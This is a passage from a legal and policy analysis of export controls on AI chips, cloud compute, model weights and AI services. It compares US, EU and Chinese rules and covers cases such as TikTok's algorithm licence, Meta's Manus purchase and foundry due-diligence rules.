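The same rule requires an export licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who rents them. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. This exemption doesn't apply to § 744.24, so an American cloud company still has to count the Chinese customers of its data centre in Singapore.

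### Data centres in the United States

Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company can apparently rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone obtaining an export licence, although renting them in Singapore would require one. The American provider would still have to consider sanctions and the controls on support for weapons and military intelligence.

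This gap makes some sense, because American officials can investigate a provider in Virginia much more easily than one in Johor. But the customer gets the same computing power in either place, and the provider can now usually send the customer the finished model weights without an export licence.

*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a proposal that would give officials more information about such customers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the bill in June. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.

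### An older rule with a new reading

BIS also argues that some rentals already needed an export licence. A 2023 rule required one for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In the introduction to the 2026 rule, BIS says that this has always covered chips for a data centre where such a company is the exclusive or main remote user, using more than 50% of the computing power. BIS adds that companies that broke the rule should report themselves.

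The two tests can give opposite answers. In these examples, all the chips are H100s, and the supplier knows who will rent them:

| Data centre | Chips rented to one Chinese company | TPP rented | § 744.24 | 2023 rule, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips in Japan | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Export licence | No export licence, because the share is 10% |
| 600 chips in Japan | 600 | 9.5 million | No export licence, because the total is below the threshold | Export licence |
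| 10,000 chips in Japan | 500 | 7.9 million | No export licence | No export licence |
| 8,000 chips in Virginia | 5,000 | 79.2 million | Not covered | Not covered |

The wording gives BIS some support, because a seller can supply chips "for" a company without sending them "to" it. However, Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), written when the 2023 rule came out, explained that the related controls on foreign-made chips were meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches, and did not mention rentals. BIS published the 50% figure three years after the rule took effect, so companies could not have used it to check their earlier sales.

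BIS's guidance in between also left the matter unclear. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told genuine data-centre operators that that month's guidance did not require them to stop using their advanced chips, provided they were otherwise following the EAR. An operator with a large Chinese customer could reasonably have found this reassuring, even though it may not have been following the EAR under BIS's later reading.

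Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. Those claims seem weaker than the new rule itself, particularly as a basis for penalties. A supplier that knowingly built a data centre for one Chinese company has more reason to worry than one whose Chinese customers gradually grew to 51%.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The new rule also raises the question of whether Congress has given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over remote access. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The release also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign that departments disagreed about issuing it.

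BIS previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. According to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the Export Control Reform Act does not explicitly address remote access.

This is evidence against BIS's position, but it isn't conclusive, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they already claim. BIS has a fairly strong case when it restricts a new shipment of chips because of their intended use, as it has done with other items for decades. Its position is harder to defend when an operator lawfully owns the chips and the government objects only to the service the operator sells.

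The bill would remove much of this doubt. The summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network such as the internet, to an item under US jurisdiction. That definition doesn't seem to require the item to be abroad, so BIS could perhaps use the new power to cover data centres in Virginia. The definition might also support controls on hosted models, since a model on an American server is an item that customers reach through a network.

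The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. Two Republicans and two Democrats had already introduced a Senate version in December 2025. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

Part of the idea may become law through another bill. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the provisions will probably become law. As Eastland describes them, they would not cover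 data centres in the United States.

### What Americans may do for foreign customers

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts people and companies rather than items. It applies to "US persons", which includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. They need an export licence to "support" certain activities, mainly work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, work on missiles in some countries, and work for the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

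Support includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist one of these activities. An American consultant in Dubai can therefore break the rule by giving advice from memory, without sending a file or handling an American product.

In October 2022, BIS extended the section to civilian activities by restricting American help for factories in China that make advanced chips. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) notes that the restriction applied even where no product was subject to the EAR. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. A year later, BIS relaxed the restriction to make it easier for Americans to work for companies based in the United States and close allies.

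There is no similar rule for AI models in general. The engineer in Shenzhen can usually help a private company train a civilian model without an export licence, but needs one if they know the model is for Chinese military intelligence.

BIS explained how these controls apply to AI in a policy statement on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The statement dealt with training models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. It warned that an export licence may be necessary in three situations, if the person involved knows that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose:

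- A supplier sends advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider that will train the model for such a company.
- A cloud provider that already has the chips starts using them for this.
- A US person provides support or any other service that helps with the training.

The first two situations resemble those in § 744.24, but the 2025 statement depended on what the model was for. A chip supplier could comply if it had no reason to suspect a weapons or intelligence purpose. Since November 2026, it also has to ask where the customer is headquartered and how many chips the customer will use, whatever the model's purpose.

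The knowledge requirement is a particular problem for general-purpose models. A company that fine-tunes a model to find faults in software may not know whether its customer will repair the faults or attack someone else's computers. If it has no warning signs, it probably lacks the required knowledge. But BIS can send a US person an "is informed" letter requiring an export licence for specific support, so BIS doesn't have to rely on the provider's suspicions.

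### Defence services

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control services more directly. A "defense service" includes helping a foreign person to design, develop, test, repair or use an item on the US Munitions List (a "defense article"). It also includes military training of foreign forces. An American company usually needs the State Department to approve a technical assistance agreement before starting the work. The department's policy is to refuse approval for China.

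The rule applies even if everything the American explains is already public. Someone could publish a paper on guidance software but might need approval to help a foreign engineer apply that paper to a particular missile. Under the EAR, by contrast, help based on published information needs an export licence only if a control such as § 744.6 applies.

The Justice Department applied the rule to three former members of the US intelligence services or military who worked as managers for a company in the United Arab Emirates that hacked computers for the Emirati government. The company hired them in large part for their expertise. According to the department, they had been told several times that this work was a defence service, but they carried on without approval. In September 2021 they agreed to pay about $1.7 million in total to avoid prosecution for export control and computer crime offences.

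Whether an AI company's work is a defence service usually depends on whether it concerns a defence article. For a foreign customer, fine-tuning a model to guide a listed missile would be a defence service, while fine-tuning a general model to answer an army's payroll questions normally wouldn't be. The provider of a less clear-cut tool, such as one that analyses satellite images for both farmers and soldiers, may need a ruling on whether the tool is a defence article.

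The EU also controls technical assistance, which its Dual-use Regulation defines to include advice, training and passing on skills, even by telephone. An EU provider needs authorisation if the help relates to a listed item and the provider knows the item is for one of the weapons-related or military uses the regulation covers. Help with an unlisted AI model would therefore often fall outside this control.

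### Bans on services to Russia

Sanctions on Russia name the forbidden services, so nobody has to find an item first. In June 2024, the US Treasury banned two groups of services to anyone located in Russia, with effect from 12 September:

- IT consultancy and design services.
- IT support and cloud-based services for enterprise management software, such as programs for accounts and supply chains, and for design and manufacturing software.

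An American company that sold a Russian factory online access to a design program would break the second ban, even if it never sent a copy. BIS adopted a matching control on copies of the same kinds of software, including EAR99 programs. With both rules in place, the government doesn't have to settle whether cloud access is an export. There are exceptions, including for Russian subsidiaries of American companies.

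The American ban doesn't name AI services. A hosted chatbot isn't obviously enterprise management software, though a version built into an accounting program could be. Customising a model for a Russian bank might count as IT design. Other sanctions may apply, particularly if the bank is on a Treasury list.

The EU has been more explicit about controlling services. It banned IT consultancy for the Russian government and Russian companies in October 2022, and added software for business management and industrial design in December 2023. In October 2025, its nineteenth sanctions package extended the ban to AI services and high-performance computing. The EU says AI services include access to models and to platforms for training, fine-tuning and running them.

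The ban covers ordinary civilian customers as well as military ones. A French company can't offer a hosted model to a Russian furniture maker unless an exemption or authorisation applies. The company doesn't have to count chips or work out whether the model's answers count as technology. This makes the rule clear, but it also stops plenty of harmless business, which governments are more willing to accept for Russia than for a trading partner as important as China.

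### AI development sold as a service

An AI developer can outsource much of its work to other companies. A fine-tuning service trains a model on the customer's data, and an evaluation service tests a model and reports its weaknesses. Some companies sell training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks and receives scores. An environment might give the model a faulty program and reward it for fixing the program correctly.

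In every row of the table, the provider works on its own servers and does not send the customer any listed software or technology. The provider is American in every row except the last.

| Customer | Fine-tuning | Evaluation | Training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian accounting company | Usually no export licence | Usually no export licence | Usually no export licence |
| Private Chinese company, civilian model | § 744.24 matters if the work uses enough advanced chips abroad | Same, but few evaluations are large enough | Same, but many environments need few AI chips |
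| Chinese military-intelligence service | Export licence under § 744.6 | Export licence under § 744.6 | Export licence under § 744.6 |
| Foreign maker of a missile on the Munitions List, for its guidance model | State Department approval | State Department approval | State Department approval |
| Russian company | May be a banned IT design service | May be banned IT consultancy | Unclear |
| Russian company, EU provider | Banned | Possibly banned, as an AI service or IT consultancy | Probably banned, as a platform for training |

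Section 744.24 fits training environments badly because it measures the computing power that a Chinese company receives, not the value of well-designed tasks and accurate scores. The company's model may run on chips in China while the environment runs on ordinary processors in Oregon, so the provider supplies almost no TPP. Yet a good environment could improve the model more than a few hundred more chips would.

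The ordinary export rules can still apply, depending on how the service is delivered. If the fine-tuning company sends the customer the finished weights, or the environment company supplies a copy that the customer can install, it is exporting an item as well as providing a service.

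## How China controls the licensing of algorithms

Under China's technology export rules, unlike the American ones, licensing a product to a foreign company can itself be the export. The State Council's *Administrative Regulations on Technology Import and Export* (2020) cover any transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. These transfers include selling or licensing a patent, passing on technical secrets (know-how) and providing technical services.

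JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, warns that some exports may also need permission under the separate Export Control Law, for example when a civilian technology goes to a buyer on China's control list.

### Prohibited, restricted and free technologies

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry publish a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Companies may export any other technology unless another law restricts it.

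The catalogue covers much more than security technologies. CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), lists methods for refining rare earths and for making xuan paper, a calligraphy paper, among the prohibited technologies. The ministries can restrict a technology to protect national security, the public interest, public morality, health or the environment.

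Each entry has "control points", which describe the technical content it covers. Only some of these set a threshold. For example, technology for translating Chinese into foreign languages is restricted only if it scores above 4.5 out of 5 on a machine translation assessment.

### Two approvals for a restricted technology

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has a restricted algorithm for recommending products, and a Norwegian online shop wants to license it. MOFCOM's *禁止出口限制出口技术管理办法* (2009), the ministry's measures on restricted technologies, set out the procedure:

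1. The Hangzhou company applies to the provincial commerce department before it begins substantive negotiations. If the algorithm is a state secret, it needs a separate secrecy review first.
2. The commerce department considers whether the export fits China's trade policy, industrial policy and international commitments. The provincial science department asks experts to assess the technology, including any risk to national security. Together they have 30 working days.
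3. If they approve, the company receives a letter of intent, valid for three years. Only then may it negotiate in substance or make binding promises to the shop.
4. After signing the contract, the company submits a copy with the letter of intent, a list of the technical documents it will export and proof of both parties' legal status. Officials have 15 working days to check that the contract is authentic and decide whether to issue the export licence. The contract takes effect on the day they issue it.

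At the first stage, the company describes the technology on MOFCOM's application form, gives its main performance figures and compares it with similar technologies. The company also has to attach complete instructions for use and state whether the technology has military uses. Experts could probably judge the algorithm fairly well from this information, although the measures don't require them to run it.

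The form requires less information about the buyer. It requires the shop's name, location, line of business and relationship to the applicant. The question about the purpose of the export covers the Hangzhou company's commercial reasons, such as earning income from the technology or helping to sell equipment. The form has no specific question about what the shop will do with the algorithm or who else will use it. An American application emphasizes the end user and end use more.

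Officials don't need to see the final price or terms when they issue the letter of intent. They receive the contract later, but the rules require them to check only its authenticity. In practice, they could presumably refuse a contract whose terms they disliked.

A company that wants to change the technology it exports must repeat the procedure. Under the State Council's regulations, a company that exports a restricted technology without permission can be prosecuted or, in less serious cases, fined one to five times its illegal income.

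### Registering contracts for free technologies

If its algorithm is not in the catalogue, the Hangzhou company can negotiate and sign a contract without seeking permission. It then registers the contract by submitting an application, a copy of the contract and proof of the parties' legal status. The authority must register the contract within three working days.

The contract is valid when the parties conclude it, even before registration. Registration involves no approval and no expert assessment of the algorithm. The registration rules, MOFCOM's *Measures for the Administration of Registration of Technology Import and Export Contracts* (2009), list their purposes as orderly administration, collecting information about the technology trade and promoting that trade. Registration is still useful to companies, which use the certificate when dealing with banks, tax offices and customs.

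The authority can therefore learn the name of the buyer and the terms of the deal without learning much about the technology.

### The 2020 catalogue and the sale of TikTok

In August 2020, President Trump tried to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app's American business. On 28 August, China added "personalized information push service technology" to the restricted part of its catalogue. The entry covers technology that is continuously trained on large amounts of data to learn what users like, model the available content and match the two. This description fits TikTok's recommendation algorithm well, as well as the software behind many shopping sites.

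Analysts quickly connected the entry with TikTok (CEP Magazine, 2020). BestHub's *Will TikTok's Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?* describes how Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, advised companies with unfinished deals in newly restricted technologies to pause negotiations and apply for permission. He used ByteDance as an example.

The revision was the first in twelve years and changed 53 entries, including some on vaccines and caffeine production, so TikTok probably didn't prompt it. But officials could have added the entry on algorithms, or chosen the publication date, with the sale of TikTok in mind.

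Under the new entry, ByteDance could offer a buyer TikTok's brand and users but needed Chinese permission to include the algorithm that chose the videos, even if the United States ordered the sale. PhoneArena's *TikTok deal in limbo as China goes "not great, not terrible"* says that a 2020 deal with Oracle and Walmart collapsed after the catalogue changed. The change was probably not the only reason, since American judges also blocked Trump's ban that autumn.

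In April 2024, Congress passed a law that made the demand for a sale harder to avoid, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. China's permission was still necessary, so the two governments had to negotiate.

### What the two governments approved

The public record of those negotiations is clearer on the American side:

- On 15 September 2025, China's commerce ministry announced a framework agreement with the United States. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China's Ministry of Commerce announced framework agreement with United States*, China would review the technology exports under its own law.
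- Three days later, a ministry spokesperson said that the review would cover TikTok's technology exports and the licensing of its intellectual property, as Porylo reported in *China Will Review TikTok Licence According To Law*.
- On 25 September, Trump issued an executive order declaring the arrangement a "qualified divestiture", the kind of sale that the 2024 law required. Keller, Chuck and Cummings (2025), in *TikTok Divestiture Deal Revolves Around IP Considerations*, note that the order also delayed enforcement for 120 days.
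- On 30 October, the Chinese ministry promised to work with Washington on TikTok, but Bloomberg's *China Says It Will Work With the US on Resolving TikTok Issue* (2025) noted that it had stopped short of agreeing to the deal.
- In late December, the ministry said it hoped the companies would find a solution that complied with Chinese law.

ByteDance closed the deal on 22 January 2026. A White House official told Reuters that the U.S. and Chinese governments had both approved it, and Trump thanked President Xi for his approval. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately comment, according to the Reuters report carried by Korea JoongAng Daily, *TikTok seals deal for new U.S. joint venture to avoid ban* (2026).

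China let the deal go ahead, but neither the ministry nor ByteDance appears to have published a letter of intent or an export licence. It's therefore uncertain whether officials completed the formal procedure and, if they did, what they approved.

### What ByteDance keeps

ByteDance owns 19.9% of the new American venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX own 15% each, and other investors own the rest. The venture protects American users' data and decides how to moderate content. It also retrains, tests and updates the recommendation algorithm on American data, in Oracle's cloud.

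ByteDance seems to have kept ownership of the underlying algorithm and licensed it to the venture. *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) notes that the companies haven't disclosed the licence terms. Reuters' sources said in September 2025 that a separate division, wholly owned by ByteDance, would run the profitable parts of the American business, such as advertising and e-commerce.

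MacCarthy and Schonander worry that the licence might forbid the venture from removing content controls that Chinese law requires, or that retraining might leave some of the algorithm's biases in place. Publishing the licence terms would settle the first concern, but researchers would have to test the app to settle the second.

The licence may also give China some influence over later versions. ByteDance might need a new Chinese approval to supply a substantially different algorithm, but the venture isn't exporting anything from China when it retrains the algorithm in the United States. The procedure was not designed for software that changes every week, and it's unclear how large a change would require a new approval.

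### Meta's purchase of Manus

In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks for users, for more than $2 billion. Engineers in China had developed the early version, but the company had moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore earlier that year. Reuters' sources said that neither company sought Chinese approval for the sale or the move, according to The Standard's *Blocking of Meta's AI startup buy raises risk*.

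On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would assess Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus under several sets of rules, including those on export control and technology exports (Caixin's *China to Review Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026)). But a different authority, the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, prohibited the acquisition on 27 April and ordered the parties to undo it (Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026)).

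Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the case, stresses that officials made no public finding under the technology export rules. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, argues that the deal raised serious export control concerns because engineers had developed much of the technology in China. This is plausible but depends on whether the catalogue covered the technology. Manus built its agent on other companies' models, and the catalogue restricts AI interfaces only if they are specialised for Chinese or for minority languages.

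If the technology was free to export, the catalogue gave officials no basis for blocking the sale, but the investment review didn't require them to identify a restricted technology. *What is China really blocking with the Manus deal ban?* (2026), from the Chinese state news service ECNS, defended looking at a deal's substance rather than its form, and emphasised that people, technology and data had all left China. Companies can appeal or sue over a technology export decision, but not over a security review decision, which is final.

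In August 2026, Manus announced that it would again operate independently of Meta. It planned to delete some data from its time under Meta's ownership, but any knowledge Meta's engineers gained during that period is much harder to remove.

### Beyond a list of items

China's rules cover some transfers that American rules mostly do not. Anyone can read a published patent, so the information in it is normally outside the EAR. In China, licensing that patent to a foreign company still counts as exporting technology, and needs an export licence if the technology is restricted. The same applies if an engineer from the Hangzhou company flies to Oslo and helps the shop build a recommendation system from memory, since a technical service can be an export.

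Chinese officials also don't have to decide whether model weights are software or technology, a question that matters under the American and EU definitions. A company that licenses weights trained to recommend videos is transferring recommendation technology in either case.

The procedure fits other cases badly. A developer who publishes weights for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do, has no buyer to name and no contract to submit. It's also unclear whether a foreign customer who uses a hosted model counts as receiving a technical service or only the model's answers.

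Officials have much discretion over licensing. The measures don't define "substantive negotiation", so a company can't be sure how much it may discuss with a buyer before applying. Officials can refuse an export because it doesn't fit industrial policy, even if the buyer and the use are harmless. The ministries can also restrict a technology while a company is negotiating its sale, and the 2023 version of the catalogue took effect on the day they published it, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023).

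An American "is informed" letter can change a company's obligations as suddenly as a new entry in China's catalogue, but the catalogue entry is public and applies to every exporter. The TikTok licence suggests that the outcome of an application can also depend on diplomacy. In the September 2025 framework, the United States indicated that it was willing to reduce related investment restrictions, a concession the Hangzhou company could not offer in its own application.

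## Whether an eligible buyer can receive an item nobody has reviewed

An eligible buyer can lawfully receive an item that no official has reviewed, and most software exports probably work this way. The Norwegian accounting company can download the code checker because the seller classified it as EAR99, which didn't require anyone's approval. But if the seller sends a version without a required export licence or official filing, the export is unlawful even if the buyer is eligible.

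The seller usually decides whether an item fits the permission, and the seller also gains most from the sale. When an unreviewed item reaches an eligible buyer, there are three possible outcomes:

- Breach: the export needed an export licence or had to meet some other condition, and the seller went ahead without it.
- Lawful avoidance: a control covers the obvious way of doing the deal, so the parties choose another way that it doesn't cover.
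- No control: the transfer didn't need permission in any form.

Outsiders would struggle to tell these cases apart because in each one the customer receives what it paid for and no one informs officials.

The Export Control Reform Act allows up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful breach. BIS can impose civil penalties even for an honest mistake, up to twice the value of the transaction or roughly $300,000 before inflation adjustments, whichever is higher. It can also bar a company from exporting. The buyer can be affected too, because the EAR's General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to use, resell or service an item knowing that its export broke the rules. An innocent Norwegian company that learns of the seller's mistake may have to stop using the program until BIS gives permission.

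### A wrong classification

Suppose the seller releases the version of the code checker that writes and launches attacks, and mistakenly keeps the EAR99 label. If this version contains no encryption, the sale to Norway is probably still lawful, because licence exception ACE covers it without any filing. Selling the same version to an accounting firm in Shanghai is a breach, because ACE doesn't cover that customer.

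If the attack version encrypts its traffic, the sale to Norway is also a breach, because the seller had not sent BIS a classification request. The buyer is eligible, but licence exception ENC would have allowed the sale only after that request, which gives officials the chance to review the item.

Few outsiders can notice a wrong classification, because a download needs no export filing and there is no parcel for customs officers to inspect. The mistake might be discovered when an employee complains, when an acquirer's lawyers review the seller's old classifications, or when BIS asks for records. In the Cadence case, employees knew who the customer was and hid the name, whereas a company that misclassifies an item may not be hiding anything, because everyone there believes the classification is correct.

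### A product that changes after its classification

A classification describes a product as it was on a particular day. The code checker's developer might retrain the model in March on examples of real attacks and find that the April version can write new attacks. The program around the model would be unchanged, and the release notes might list only that the new version finds more bugs.

Whether the April version is still EAR99 depends partly on why the company retrained it. The product is probably specially designed for attacks if the company wanted to sell an attack tool, but probably not if it wanted better bug reports and the new ability was a side effect. The evidence is in the company's design notes and emails, which officials would normally see only in an investigation.

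Engineers are the people most likely to notice the change, since many companies test each model before releasing it. But the test results may never reach the staff who handle exports. If the new version needed an export licence and the company exported it without one, the company is in breach and faces the usual penalties, even if the original classification was correct.

A seller relying on ENC can lawfully put a far more capable model into a product that BIS reviewed years ago, leaving officials with outdated information about the product. If a buyer is added to the Entity List, the next software key needs an export licence even though the program hasn't changed.

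### A product in several parts

The EAR prohibit any action taken with intent to evade them. A seller therefore violates them by splitting a listed program into harmless-looking pieces that it knows the buyer will reassemble, even if each piece would be EAR99 by itself.

Many products come in parts for ordinary reasons, though. The Norwegian company might download a published model from a public website and buy only the add-on from the American seller. The published model is outside the EAR and the add-on is EAR99, so the company needs no permission for either. No rule requires anyone to show the combination to an official, so no official sees it.

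Often only the buyer handles all the parts. Two suppliers in different countries may each send one without knowing about the other, so neither can be said to have intended the combined result. BIS faced a version of this problem with physical goods in the chip industry, and stopped letting manufacturers rely solely on their customers' descriptions of a product.

### Chip foundries and the presumption of control

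A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. It knows its own manufacturing process but relies on the customer to say what the chip is for and how fast it will run. Until 2025, a foundry could generally accept the customer's description unless there were warning signs. One such sign, Red Flag 19, applied to products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use.

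The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this had failed. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were powerful enough to need an export licence. A customer could also order a chip just under that number and have another company package it into something more powerful. (Packaging means enclosing one or more chips in a finished component.) The foundry couldn't always check the design, because its contract might forbid it to analyse the customer's files, and a design file doesn't readily show how the chip will perform.

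The discovery of a chip from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside a Huawei processor almost certainly prompted the rule, though the rule doesn't name the case. The research firm TechInsights found the chip when it took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B in October 2024. TSMC had needed an export licence to supply Huawei since 2020. News reports traced the design to Sophgo, a Chinese company that wasn't on the Entity List at the time. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List in January 2025.

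As far as TSMC could tell from the lists, Sophgo was an eligible buyer, and no official had reviewed the chip. The January 2025 rule responded by reversing the starting assumption. In its original form, it worked like this:

1. The foundry asks whether it is making a logic chip, which processes data rather than storing it, with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one. If not, the presumption doesn't apply.
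2. If so, the foundry must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip, whatever the customer says.
3. If the designer is "approved" or "authorised", the foundry can rely on the designer's statement that the chip is below the control limits.
4. For other designers, the foundry can rely on the finished chip. The presumption falls away if the chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, initially 30 billion, and either the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms the count.
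5. If none of this works, the foundry treats the chip as controlled and applies for an export licence wherever such chips need one.

BIS chose these measures because people other than the customer can verify them. The foundry knows which process it used, and the company that packages the chip can help establish how many transistors it has.

The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. The list of approved packaging companies had 24. New applicants go through the same interagency process as validated end users. Companies based in China or another D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there, can't apply, because BIS thinks they could face pressure to give foundries false information.

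Authorised designers are companies from Taiwan or a few dozen partner countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hasn't vetted individually. They have to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter along with a list of the chips it sold them. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about each designer, with questions such as whether anyone seems to be overpaying. The status was meant to be temporary, for companies that hadn't yet applied for approval. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved the deadline for applying from April to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer will keep authorised status for only 180 days from its application.

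Even under this rule, an approved designer can receive a chip that no official has examined. Officials vet the designer and then let the foundry accept its word about every chip. However, an approved designer has more to lose by lying than an unknown company does.

### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways out

Under the November 2026 rule, many designers can no longer rely on the transistor count and generally need to be approved or authorised instead. According to National Law Review, the change applies to designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

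For example, a Chinese company might design a phone chip with 12 billion transistors. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC could have packaged the chip, confirmed the transistor count and shipped it without an export licence. Now TSMC can't use the count to avoid needing a licence, and a Chinese company can't become approved or authorised, so TSMC has to treat the phone chip as a data-centre chip and apply for a licence.

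A foundry also now needs a licence to export a chip to any destination if the chip really is in the controlled class and its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers of advanced chips can't be authorised, because Israel isn't in the qualifying country groups, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

BIS wants more oversight of companies that use factories in other countries to make advanced chips. The South Korean newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the target as Chinese companies that order through shell companies elsewhere. It adds that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies may also suffer because they used the quicker route for foreign designers.

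### Would a presumption work for software or weights?

A presumption suits foundries because very few of them can make advanced chips, and they can measure something relevant about each chip. There is also a list entry that the chip can be presumed to fall under.

Ordinary software has no equivalent of the foundry, because thousands of companies write programs and sell them directly. There is also no way to measure a file and tell whether it is an attack tool. If a rule presumed that programs like the code checker were controlled until the seller proved otherwise, sellers would mostly be filing paperwork for ordinary products such as accounting software.

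Weights are a more plausible candidate, at least for the largest models. The cloud company whose chips train the model is the closest thing to a foundry. It knows how much computing power it has supplied, though it may not know what the model can do. Training with 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, which no cloud company could overlook. A rule could presume that weights from such a run are controlled unless the developer is approved or tests show that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities.

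This would still have several weaknesses. Some leading developers run their own data centres, so they would be applying the presumption to themselves. Small specialised models and most fine-tuning would fall below any workable threshold. Tests are also weaker evidence than transistor counts, because a model that fails to help a tester build a weapon might help someone who asks more skilfully.

Because published material is excluded from the EAR, a developer that couldn't overcome the presumption for one foreign customer could avoid the controls by publishing the weights for everyone. The rule might therefore encourage releases that nobody can undo. BIS would also need a new list entry for weights, because it removed the old one.

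A presumption could therefore work for a few closed models if BIS also decided what to do about publication, but it would be a poor way to control software in general.

### Hosted access in place of delivery

A seller that needs an export licence to deliver a program may be able to let the customer use it on the seller's servers instead. Under the older BIS reading, which still seems the better one, this is normally a lawful way to avoid the licence requirement. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic shows that the government can also take the opposite view, at least for a time.

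Renting chips raises a similar issue. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres to get around American restrictions. If BIS's later reading of its 2023 rule is right, some suppliers had been violating export controls for years while believing they were lawfully avoiding them.

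The provider has account details, payment records and internet addresses that help it identify who is using its service. Officials see these records only if they ask for them or the provider reports them. For chips, the usual penalties for an unlicensed export apply. For hosted software, it is unclear whether BIS could punish a provider that had received no letter, particularly one that had relied on the 2014 opinion.

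### An eligible buyer that passes the item on

American export controls still apply to an American program after it leaves the country. If the Norwegian company wants to give a copy of the code checker to a company on the Entity List, it needs the same export licence the seller would have needed. It doesn't need an export licence to give a copy to an ordinary Swedish company, although the product licence may forbid it.

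The Norwegian company is mainly responsible for an unlawful transfer, but the seller can also be liable if it knew the transfer would happen or ignored warning signs. Reviewing the program before the original sale wouldn't have prevented the transfer, because the program was harmless enough to send to Norway and the problem was its next destination.

A seller may notice if someone activates a software key in an unexpected country. A weights file has no activation step unless the developer adds one, and it works equally well for anyone who has a copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put the Norwegian company on the Entity List or ban it from receiving American items, which may hurt the company more than a fine that is difficult to collect abroad. For the November 2026 chip rule, BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or stricter treatment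 under its own rules.

A customer of a hosted service can't pass on the program, but it can share or resell its account. Doing so usually breaks the provider's terms, and is one of the main ways Chinese developers have gained access to American models.

### Answers that train a rival model

Export law mostly doesn't restrict distillation, because few of the answers a developer collects to train its own model contain controlled technology. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, states that distillation isn't illegal. In most cases, the restrictions come from contracts instead.

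OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without its permission. Both companies also refuse customers in some regions. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another unsupported region.

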